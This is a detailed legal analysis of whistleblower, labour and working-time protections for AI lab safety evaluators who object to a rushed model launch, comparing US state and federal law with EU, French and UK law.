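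SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger before anyone is hurt, as well as a breach. They need reasonable cause for their belief but do not have to turn out to be right. Some critics have overstated the law's limits. The Public Press reported that it protects staff only after harm has occurred, except when they correctly predict a catastrophe. This confuses what employees may report with the definition of a critical safety incident. Most such incidents involve actual harm, but the term only determines which employees the act covers.

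Wiener described protecting people who report unsafe but legal practices as a bold step. The Public Press pointed out that older laws already did this in other industries, including health care in California. The September changes hurt contractors most, along with engineers outside the safety teams who see a danger that breaks no law. The changes matter less to an employee who can show that the lab skipped a promised test.

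### New York protects objections and refusals

New York's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law section 740 (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*), suits a dispute over a launch much better. It applies to all private employers and protects current and former employees and most individual contractors.

An employee needs only a reasonable belief to report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger. She does not have to show a risk to 50 people, and LawAI reads the statute as covering significant harm to even one person. The statute also protects an employee who objects to such a practice or refuses to take part in it, whether or not raising the problem was part of her job.

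An employee who wins can get her job back, or compensation in its place, plus lost pay and legal costs. The court can add a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. But if the court finds her case had no basis in law or fact, it may order her to pay the employer's legal fees.

Section 740 is a New York employment law, so an evaluator who works in San Francisco could not normally rely on it. A lab may therefore be free to punish a refusal in one office but not in another.

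### What the new AI laws in New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's Attorney General, but the final version does not. Cooley writes that the amendments signed in March 2026 removed the protection, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the removal in an earlier round of changes.

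The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes it illegal for a large developer to fail to follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The act also leaves rights under existing law intact. From 2027, a New York employee who reports a skipped test can therefore rely on section 740 because the lab has broken a law, and she no longer has to prove a danger as well. As in California, this works only if the framework promised the test.

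The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike the RAISE Act, it protects staff. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a covered employee almost word for word as California does. These employees may report a violation of the act or a substantial public safety risk arising from a catastrophic AI risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

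It is less clear how an Illinois employee would enforce this. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the new act, whereas California lets covered employees sue for retaliation. But SB 315 also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An employee who wants to sue would probably have to use that older law.

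Illinois law also requires a check that does not depend on an employee speaking up. From 2028, large developers must pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who asks for the records of a promised test might find that the lab never finished it, but the audit could come months after the launch.

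### The New York Attorney General's call for reports

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct by AI developers, as Gurrieri reported in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (2026). Her office set up a confidential online portal for complaints. In November it created a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

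A law firm writing on Mondaq warns companies that the appeal will probably bring more complaints and that punishing a complainant carries significant legal risk. But the appeal gives employees no new rights, and an employee who goes straight to the portal could be making a serious mistake, because section 740 normally requires her to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem, before reporting it to a public body.

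An employee can skip notifying her supervisor if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it. Both exceptions could apply shortly before a launch, especially if the supervisor chose the date. Still, an email to the supervisor takes a few minutes and removes most of the doubt.

In October 2026, New York City's council was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to Boston 25 News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*.

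### Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and a stock-market listing

Two federal laws protect people who report wrongdoing against investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or a breach of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator. They may report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Luskin lists the remedies as reinstatement with seniority, back pay with interest, compensatory damages and special damages. These are much clearer than the remedies in SB 53.

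The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report breaches of securities law. It can apply to private companies, because they also sell shares to investors, and Luskin points out that it sets no minimum amount of financial harm. But since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, it has protected only people who have reported to the SEC, so it doesn't protect an evaluator who complains only to her manager.

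Neither law protects an employee merely for saying that a launch is dangerous. The employee has to connect the danger to something the company told investors. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, so their staff already have Sarbanes-Oxley rights. If a private lab went public, its employees would gain the same rights, and the lab would have to regularly publish statements about its business and risks.

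Those statements could give a safety employee something to report. If an annual report assured shareholders that the lab fully tests every model before release, an evaluator who knew that managers had cut several tests short might reasonably believe that the company was misleading investors. A vague sentence about taking safety seriously would not help her much. A stock market listing would therefore add a second set of promises that she could compare with what the lab does, though lawyers would write that set just as carefully as the first.

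### The evaluator's case

The evaluator in California now has 70 hours for her test instead of the planned 80.

In act (a), she tells her manager that the launch is unsafe. She is a covered employee, her manager is a permitted recipient, and help with a biological weapon is on SB 53's list. But losing an eighth of the planned time shows only that she will know less than she should, which does not give her reasonable cause to believe that the model is dangerous. Her claim is good if the tests so far have shown the model guiding people through steps they could not find elsewhere, and weak if they have shown nothing alarming. In New York, she would not have to meet the 50-person threshold and the law would protect the objection itself, but she would still need to identify a specific danger.

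Act (b) is much safer. She says that the lab promised the full test in its framework. If the lab is a large frontier developer, this amounts to reporting that it is breaking state law. She doesn't have to be right as long as her reading of the framework is reasonable. The lab would probably reply that 70 hours of testing is still the full test, so she should name the parts she will have to leave out. "We will not run the last two experiments" is far better than "we need more time", unless the lab promised 80 hours in the framework.

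Act (d), her refusal to sign off, is the riskiest in California. Section 1107.1 protects disclosures and does not mention refusals, so she has to rely on section 1102.5(c) and show that signing would actually have meant taking part in a breach of the law. If her signature certifies that she completed the test as the framework requires, and she did not, the lab may be asking her to help it make a false statement about its compliance. If it only records her opinion that the model is ready, a court is more likely to see her refusal as a disagreement with management.

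In New York, an employee's refusal should be protected if she reasonably believed that the launch was illegal or posed a substantial and specific danger. The lab could still defend itself by proving that it punished her for some other reason. In either state, it would be safer for her to give her reasons in writing before refusing, since the written reasons may be protected even if the refusal is not.

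## Does US law protect an employee who objects to long hours?

The evaluator's rushed test would take 70 hours in five days. By staff accounts, weeks that long are not rare at the leading labs. According to TechSpot, current and former employees told the BBC in August 2026 that big development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI reported working at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025. Neither company responded to the BBC.

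Ten months earlier, the Wall Street Journal's *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) had reported similar figures, with top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. Some employers are open about long hours. Rilla, a New York AI start-up that is not a frontier lab, told applicants in its job advertisements to expect about 70 hours a week in person (Fortune, 2025). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has spoken publicly about his own 90-hour weeks, according to *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of other outlets' reporting.

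This evidence is thin, because no lab is known to have published its staff's hours and no known survey has measured them. The figures come from what people told reporters, and the Journal's figures describe top researchers and executives, who may work longer hours than safety evaluators. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* notes that many of the Journal's interviewees said they kept these hours by choice. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that core staff at OpenAI often seem to love the work, even on a "996" schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week). But Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the lab she had co-founded, in July 2026 and said the role was taking a toll on her health, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI.

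None of these accounts describes retaliation for objecting to long hours. The closest is a former Meta employee's remark about managers who moved staff onto AI teams: "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit."

### Why long hours are usually legal

US federal law sets no maximum working week for adults, whereas the European Union limits the average week to 48 hours (Andersen, 2026, *AI skulle ge mer fritid*). The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal statute on wages and hours, only requires employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate after 40 hours. It exempts most salaried professionals, managers and well-paid software specialists. These exemptions cover most of a lab's technical staff, who therefore earn the same salary for a 70-hour week as for a 40-hour one.

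If the evaluator's only complaint is the length of her day, she has no breach of the law to report, so California's general whistleblower statute doesn't help her. But a lab that wrongly treats an hourly worker as exempt and withholds overtime pay is breaking the law, and the worker may report it. California also forbids employers to cause their staff to work more than six days in seven, although an employer may postpone rest days within the same month when the job reasonably requires it. The state's Supreme Court held in 2017 that employees may choose to work the seventh day as long as the employer does not push them into it. It is less clear whether the rule covers salaried professionals. If it does, a manager who orders a month of seven-day weeks before a launch has probably broken it, though the evaluator's five-day sprint would not break it.

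### The right to protest together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who protest their hours, even if the hours are legal. Section 7 gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", and section 8 forbids employers from punishing them for it. The act covers most private-sector employees, with or without a union. A federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces it.

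The leading case for staff without a union is *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962). Seven workers at a Baltimore machine shop walked out on a very cold day in January 1959 after the furnace broke down, and the company fired them. The Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's finding that the men had acted together to protest against the lack of heat and that the company had broken the law (opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity*). The men did not have to make a formal demand first, and the Court refused to consider whether walking out was reasonable. Staff who protest together against fourteen-hour days do not have to show that such days are illegal or dangerous, which is a large advantage over whistleblower law.

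How employees protest matters more. The National Labor Relations Board generally protects a single walkout, but not a partial strike, in which employees stay on the job and keep refusing part of it. Three evaluators who go home at six once, in protest, are therefore much safer than three who announce that they will leave at six every day until the launch. Even a lawful strike is risky, because although an employer may not fire employees for striking over hours or pay, it may hire permanent replacements for them.

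Under Section 502 of the labour law, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not on strike. This mainly helps union members whose contract forbids strikes. The Supreme Court requires objective evidence of the danger. The danger must also be at the employees' own workplace, so the risk that a model could help a stranger make a pathogen would not qualify.

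Supervisors have no rights under section 7. The act defines them as people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees on the company's behalf. Courts have also excluded managers who make company policy. Most evaluators should be covered, but a team lead who decides which colleague runs which test may not be. A lab might argue that an evaluator whose approval is required to launch a model is making company policy. That argument is weak if she only checks the model against criteria that other people have set, but it gets stronger the more say she has over the launch.

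### Protests on behalf of the public

In early July 2002, a nursing home near Buffalo, New York, became dangerously hot. The older parts of the building had no central air-conditioning, and the home had sent four patients to hospital. Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant, and Carol Gunnersen, a nurse, called the state's Patient Care Hotline together. Reed, pretending to be a resident's relative, said that several residents were dehydrated, that the staff had no water and that she was very hot. The home suspended both women and then fired Reed.

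In *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc* (2004), usually known as *Waters of Orchard Park*, the NLRB ruled 3–2 for the home. It accepted that the women had acted together, but held that they had done so for the residents and not for themselves as employees. Reed had mentioned the heat and the lack of water for staff, but both women later testified that they had called about the residents. The majority commended them and suggested that state whistleblower law might help them instead. One member of the majority compared the residents' well-being to a factory's product, and said that workers may care a great deal about a product without it being a condition of their employment. The comparison is awkward for AI safety staff, because they are worried about an actual product.

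The Board does not appear to have overruled this decision. The two dissenting members argued that patient care is inseparable from the working conditions of the people who provide it. Safety evaluators could make the same argument about their own work. It is a good argument, but they would be asking the Board to adopt a view it rejected in 2004.

They would do better to rely on the cases that the majority distinguished. In one, nurses had complained about staffing levels and the number of patients each had to look after. In another, ambulance crews had complained about inadequate equipment. The majority also wrote that Reed and Gunnersen's call could have been protected if they had complained that their own thirst was making them unable to care for the residents. Small changes of wording could therefore decide whether three evaluators who complain together have a claim:

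| What the evaluators say | Closest comparison | Does section 7 protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Fourteen-hour days are too long." | The walkout from the cold machine shop | Yes |
| "After fourteen hours we are too tired to test the model properly." | The Board's example of thirsty staff | Probably |
| "We need more time to do this test properly." | The ambulance crews' equipment | Uncertain |
| "The model is too dangerous to launch on Friday." | The call about the residents | Probably not |

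It is unclear whether US law protects a request for more time, because the ambulance crews had a personal stake in their complaint. They could have lost their licences or been sued if they gave poor care without the required equipment. AI evaluators have no licence to lose, but they might establish a personal stake by showing that managers blame them for tests that miss something.

The complaint about hours also has to be true. The Board says it goes by the objective facts, but it used Reed's and Gunnersen's testimony against them. An evaluator who admitted under oath that she had never minded the hours and cared only about the public would give the lab the same argument. Many people in her position will object on both grounds and can honestly say so.

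A complaint about hours may protect the staff without making the launch safer. The lab could resolve the complaint by going back to eight-hour days and keeping the Friday launch, which would leave 40 hours for a test planned to take 80.

### Complaints to the press

Section 7 can protect complaints to outsiders whom California's whistleblower statutes leave out, including journalists. In a Maine case, an NLRB judge found that a hospital had illegally fired an employee, Young, for sending a newspaper a letter that was partly about short staffing. The Board agreed in 2020.

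The protection has limits. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court allowed a television station to fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. An AI evaluator who tells a reporter only that her company's new model is dangerous would be in a similar position. She would be much better protected if she said that her team was working fourteen-hour days to finish the tests, provided that she left out trade secrets.

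### The Labor Board in 2026

An employee cannot sue under section 7 herself. She has six months to file a charge with the Board, and its General Counsel then decides whether to prosecute. If she wins, the Board can order the employer to reinstate her with back pay, but it cannot fine the employer.

Her rights therefore depend on a working agency, but the Board lacked the three members it needs to decide cases from January 2025 until 7 January 2026. Regional offices continued to investigate some charges during that time, and a backlog built up, according to National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026). In October 2026 the Board closed its Memphis office to save money, according to Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office*.

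Since August 2026 the Board has had three Republican members and one Democrat. By custom it overrules its precedents only with three votes, which the Republicans now have. Mondaq's *Senate Confirms Macy + Prouty To Labor Board* (2026) lists protected concerted activity among the subjects on which pending cases could change the law, though existing decisions remain binding for now. This majority seems unlikely to extend section 7 to protests on behalf of the public.

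In its first major decision, *Lion Elastomers III* (September 2026), the Board confirmed that a 2020 test applies to employees who behave abusively during a protest. Even if the General Counsel proves the usual elements of retaliation, the employer can win by proving that it would have punished the behaviour anyway, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB Goes On A Lion Hunt* (2026). An evaluator who swears at her manager in an argument about hours therefore gives the lab a possible defence, unless it usually tolerates swearing.

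Employers have also challenged the Board's constitutional basis. In 2025 SpaceX, now the parent of xAI, and other companies persuaded a federal appeals court to halt Board proceedings against them, arguing that the law unconstitutionally stopped the president from dismissing Board members at will. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, one Texas court struck out the limits on dismissal and let a Board case continue, while another blocked proceedings altogether, according to National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for July 2026* (2026). A court also permanently blocked a New York law that would have let the state's labour agency step in when the federal Board could not act, so an employee whose case stalls at the Board may have no state agency to turn to.

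### Danger to the worker

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to punish an employee for complaining about workplace safety, even if she complains alone or only to her own manager. She must file a retaliation complaint with OSHA within 30 days, and only the Labor Department can then take the case to court.

OSHA has no standard that limits the working hours of office staff. An evaluator would have to rely on the employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm "to his employees". Exhaustion can be such a hazard for a press operator. The case is harder to make for someone at a desk, though long enough hours can make anyone ill.

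The right to refuse dangerous work is narrower still. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool plant in Ohio refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen high above the factory floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks before. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld the Labor Department regulation that protected them. Under that regulation, an employee may refuse a task only if:

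- she reasonably and in good faith fears death or serious injury;
- she has no reasonable alternative;
- there is too little time for an inspector to deal with the danger;
- she has, where possible, asked the employer to correct it and the employer has not done so.

The evaluator could easily meet the condition about time, because no inspector is likely to arrive before Friday. She would almost certainly fail the first condition, because a reasonable person would expect a fourteen-hour day of testing at a desk to tire her, but not to kill or seriously injure her.

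Two workplace-safety sections of California's Labor Code are more generous, but they too cover only dangers to employees. Section 6310 protects an employee who complains to her employer or a government agency about employee safety or health, and it allows for reinstatement and lost pay. Section 6311 protects an employee who refuses to do work that would break a safety rule and create a "real and apparent hazard" to her or her fellow employees.

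Workplace-safety law protects workers and leaves other people's safety to other statutes. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims will probably be people outside the lab, and the lab's own staff are in no more danger than anyone else. Most evaluators work only with software, but a technician who handles real pathogens to check a model's instructions could infect herself if she is exhausted. Her complaint would then be an ordinary one about safety at work.

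Section 232.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers from requiring staff to keep their working conditions secret or punishing them for disclosing information about those conditions, even if the conditions are not dangerous. An employee acting alone may therefore tell colleagues, or apparently a journalist, that her team is working fourteen-hour days. The section does not permit her to reveal trade secrets, so she would have to be careful about describing what the team was testing.

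### The evaluator's protest

In act (c), the evaluator and two colleagues protest the hours together. If none of the three is a supervisor, this is a standard case of concerted activity, and section 7 protects it. The protection does not depend on the size of the lab, whether she works on catastrophic risks, or whether the protest persuades anyone that the model is dangerous.

Her case would be harder because she also called the launch unsafe, cited the safety framework and refused to sign off that week, so the lab could say that it fired her for the refusal. If it kept the two colleagues who had protested only about the hours, that would be strong evidence for the lab. A separate message about the hours from all three of them would help her, because she could at least use it to prove what the protest was about and when the lab received it.

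Section 7 protects her much less if she protests alone. One employee's complaint counts as concerted only if she is trying to start group action or is passing on a complaint that the group shares. In an NLRB legal memo from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the Board's lawyers applied this rule strictly to a nurse who had refused to work with shared isolation gowns after discussing them with a colleague. They found no evidence that the two had talked about acting together, and concluded that her refusal was not concerted. The Board relaxed the test in 2023 and now looks at all the circumstances, but this is one of the precedents that the new majority could reverse. It is therefore risky for her to say alone, "I can't work fourteen hours a day", but she is protected if she says, "The three of us think these hours are too long", and the other two have agreed, even if they don't speak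 up themselves.

California law gives her some protection if she is complaining only for herself. Section 6310 covers a complaint to her manager that the hours are damaging her health, and a court might well accept such a complaint from someone who has begun to fall ill. Section 232.5 is less certain to protect her, because a court might not regard telling her manager about a schedule he set himself as disclosing information. She could avoid most of these problems by asking her two colleagues to sign the message before she sends it.

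## What protection do lab staff have in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

Neither France nor Britain has at-will employment. A French employer needs a "real and serious" cause to dismiss an employee after the trial period, and a British employer needs a fair reason once an employee has served a qualifying period. Whistleblower law in both countries adds to that protection. In Paris or London, the evaluator would also have limits on her working hours that she lacks in California.

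### The EU whistleblower directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. An employee who sues a private company relies on that national law, so her rights depend on how well her country has implemented the directive. In a guide for AI staff, Koivula and Koch note that the European Commission found shortcomings in several countries in 2024, including in their protection against retaliation.

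The directive covers many more people than SB 53 does. It gives self-employed contractors, such as those who run tests, the same protection as employees. It also protects subcontractors' staff, shareholders, board members, trainees, former staff, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Protection extends to people at work who help someone make a report ("facilitators") and to colleagues or relatives who might suffer because of the report.

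The directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety and data protection, and of acts that defeat the purpose of those rules. It does not cover a danger that is unconnected with any rule. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive. Reasonable suspicions about breaches that are "very likely to occur" are enough. The directive therefore suits an objection made two days before a launch better than SB 53, which refers to a developer that "has violated" the act.

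Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employee may use that channel or go straight to a public authority. She may also go public, for example through a journalist, if one of these conditions applies:

- she has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
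- she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
- she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing.

California's whistleblower statutes do not protect reports to the press. But the EU directive might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, even if they had worked in Europe, because a private conversation with an outside expert is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure.

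The directive's main advantage is its rule on proof. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted on "duly justified grounds". In California, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The directive also forbids reprisals such as poor appraisals, transfers of duties, changes in working hours and psychiatric referrals.

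A staff member doesn't violate a confidentiality agreement by disclosing information if she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach of the law. An employment contract can't waive her rights or commit her in advance to private arbitration.

France goes beyond these minimum standards. Its whistleblower law, which Parliament strengthened in 2022, protects good-faith reports of a "threat or harm to the general interest" as well as reports of lawbreaking. An evaluator at a Paris lab could therefore report a dangerous launch without naming a rule it breaks. If a court finds her employer dismissed her for the report, the dismissal is void and she can return to her job.

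### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces the provision that applies the whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the act. The provision took effect on 2 August 2026. The directive already covered some AI dangers as matters of product safety or data protection, but employees no longer have to fit their complaints into one of those categories.

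Koivula and Koch warned in 2025 that member states had not yet added the AI Act to their national whistleblower laws. In a country that hasn't done so, an employer could argue that its staff don't yet have full protection. The delay matters less in France, where the whistleblower law already covers breaches of EU law in general.

The rule that a rushed launch is most likely to break is Article 55, which applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It has applied since August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. These developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, test them against deliberate misuse, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health and security. The article sets no minimum testing time, so an employee would have to argue that the shortened evaluation is no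 longer state of the art. Here too, she should name the experiments that managers have dropped.

A lab might reply that the act does not yet apply, because Article 2(8), in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the law, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This is a weak answer to an objection about Friday's launch, which would put the inadequately tested model on the market. The reply is stronger if the complaint concerns a model the lab uses only internally, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether staff can report risks from such use. The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring during tests would have faced this uncertainty in Europe.

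### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel called the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, with supporting documents, from people who have a professional connection with a model's developer. The office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report.

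The AI Office's whistleblowing tool invites reports of possible infringements and of other practices that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, but the directive covers those other practices only if they are connected with a breach of EU law. People outside Europe may also use the tool. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advised on it, explains in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that a California employee can report to the AI Office but does not gain EU protection against retaliation by doing so. The initiative adds that her main safeguard would be the office's promise to keep her identity secret.

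Anonymity protects an employee less when only three people know about a cancelled test. The tool is also too slow to stop a launch planned for the same week, because the office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report on the outcome within three months, or up to six. To object in time, an employee would have to complain to her manager as well.

Still, the office has powers that LawAI found California lacks when a danger breaks no law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and order its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can use these powers only to enforce the act, so the employee's report still needs to point to an infringement.

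### What the Code of Practice asks of labs

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter contains little about retaliation. It commits signatories to promoting "a healthy risk culture" and lists seven examples of what might indicate one. The last is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it to be true. Another is that staff can challenge decisions about risk. Because these are only examples, a signatory could fall short on one and still claim to have met the commitment in other ways.

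The code's chairs called whistleblower protection a remaining legal gap and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission opened such a channel four months later.

The code is more useful on testing. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and its management must check whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under an appendix on evaluations, evaluators should also have adequate time, for example 20 business days. An evaluator given five days could cite that figure, but it is not a minimum, and the lab could argue that her test needs less time.

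Breaking a commitment in the code is not in itself an infringement of the AI Act, so an employee who reports only that the lab has broken the code might not be protected. But if the lab relies on the code to prove that it complies with the Act, breaking the code weakens that proof. An employee is therefore more likely to be protected if she reports that the lab is failing to evaluate the model as Article 55 requires, and cites the code as evidence. California's protection is stronger on this point because of SB 53's rule on safety frameworks.

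### Protected disclosures in the UK

The UK left the EU before the directive's deadline and never adopted it. British whistleblowers rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which protects a worker who makes a "protected disclosure". Under section 43B, the disclosure may be about, among other things, a past, present or likely breach of any legal obligation, or danger to the health or safety of "any individual". The danger need not involve a breach of law or a minimum number of casualties. The worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show one of the things listed in the section and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

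This is much wider than SB 53, and the person in danger does not have to work for the company. Two requirements could still cause problems for an evaluator.

First, she must disclose information. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal explained that telling hospital managers that the wards had not been cleaned for two weeks and that needles had been left lying around would convey information, but telling them only that the hospital was not complying with safety requirements would be an allegation. The Court of Appeal later held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that an allegation can also qualify if it contains enough specific facts. "This launch is unsafe" would probably fail that test on its own.

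A danger that has not yet arisen must also be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, the appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. If a tribunal applied that reading to danger, an evaluator who thought there was a one in ten chance that a model would help someone make a weapon would struggle to qualify for protection. She could argue that a lab already endangers people when it exposes them to a serious risk, even if the harm itself is improbable. That seems the better reading of a provision about danger, but a tribunal might not accept it.

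In the UK, a worker can qualify for protection by reporting a concern to her employer. Reports to a regulator on the official list have to meet somewhat stricter conditions, and reports to the press much stricter ones. The list appears to include no regulator specifically for AI, so the UK has no equivalent of the AI Office's reporting tool. The UK act covers agency staff and many contractors, but it leaves out some people the EU directive covers, such as job applicants at a lab.

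Dismissed employees have a harder time proving causation under UK law than under California law. The disclosure must be the only or main reason for the dismissal, while in California it need only be a contributing factor. For lesser punishments in the UK, such as a bad appraisal, the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer. A dismissed whistleblower can bring a claim however short her service, and her compensation is not capped. If she applies within seven days of her dismissal and her claim looks likely to succeed, a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying her until the full hearing.

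The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the subjects a protected disclosure can cover, but added nothing about AI. Its changes to unfair dismissal law may help safety staff more. From January 2027, employees will be able to claim unfair dismissal after six months' service instead of two years, so a lab will need a fair reason to dismiss an evaluator who has worked there for six months, even if her objection was not a protected disclosure.

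### Serious and imminent danger

Sections 44 and 100 of the 1996 act protect people who act on a danger as well as those who report it. Section 100 forbids dismissing them, and section 44 forbids lesser punishments. Both sections apply when someone reasonably believes there is a "serious and imminent" danger and takes appropriate steps to protect herself "or other persons". They also apply if she leaves the workplace because of such a belief and could not reasonably be expected to avert the danger.

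The words "other persons" could matter a great deal at an AI lab. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef's job ended after he refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat. The UK appeal tribunal held that "other persons" included the restaurant's customers. Neither American workplace-safety law nor French law has such a rule. A French employee may withdraw from work she reasonably believes poses a serious and imminent danger to her own life or health, but the right does not cover protecting the public from a product.

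An evaluator who withholds approval to protect the public is in a similar position to the chef. But customers might have eaten the chicken that evening, while a released model might not help anyone do harm for months, if ever. A tribunal could easily find the danger serious but not imminent. Her case would be stronger if the lab could not withdraw the model after release, as when it publishes the weights, because Friday would then be the last chance to prevent the harm.

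### Limits on hours

The EU's Working Time Directive limits the working week to an average of 48 hours and gives workers 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24. Britain kept both rules after leaving the EU. The weekly limit does little about a short sprint because British employers normally average the hours over 17 weeks. An evaluator who works one 70-hour week and sixteen 40-hour weeks averages just under 42 hours a week.

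The daily rest rule is far more useful to her. The law requires eleven hours of rest between working days, and a fourteen-hour day leaves at most ten.

British workers can opt out of the weekly limit but not the daily rest. The opt-out must be in writing, and a worker can cancel it with between seven days' and three months' notice, depending on what she agreed. Under sections 45A and 101A of the 1996 act, an employer may not punish or dismiss her for refusing to sign an opt-out or give up her rest. France has no general opt-out. It caps most employees at 10 hours a day and 48 hours in any single week, so the evaluator's schedule would be illegal for them. These caps don't apply to the many French professionals whose contracts count days instead of hours. They must still get the 11-hour rest, unless a collective agreement allows less during an exceptional surge of work.

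A lab could rely on two exceptions in its defence. The first applies to both rules and covers people who control their own working time, such as senior executives. Some researchers may fit that description, but a lab would struggle to argue that it fits an evaluator who has just been ordered to work fourteen hours a day. The second applies to the rest rules and covers work that needs continuity, and the law gives research and development as an example. But a launch date chosen for commercial reasons does not make it technically necessary for work to continue overnight. Even where this exception applies, the employer must normally provide equivalent rest later.

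### The evaluator in Paris and London

In act (a), the evaluator tells her manager that the launch is unsafe. French law protects her if, in good faith, she reports a threat to the general interest. UK law protects her if she gives facts that tend to show a danger to someone's health or safety. But in France and the UK, as in California, lost testing time alone is weak evidence of danger, so her report is stronger if it describes what the model has already done in the tests.

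Act (b), her complaint that the lab is breaking its safety framework, needs a link to a legal duty. In Paris, she can say that the shortened test falls below what Article 55 requires. In London, she can rely on Californian law if her lab is a large developer that SB 53 covers, because section 43B(2) applies whichever country's law the employer is breaking. She can then tell her London manager that the lab is about to break California's strict rule on frameworks. UK law protects her even if the breach is only likely.

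Act (c), the protest about hours, is safer in both cities than in California, and she doesn't need her two colleagues to join her. In London she can refuse to give up her daily rest even if nobody else objects. In Paris the three of them could also strike together without a union, and their employer could not dismiss them for it unless they committed serious misconduct during the strike.

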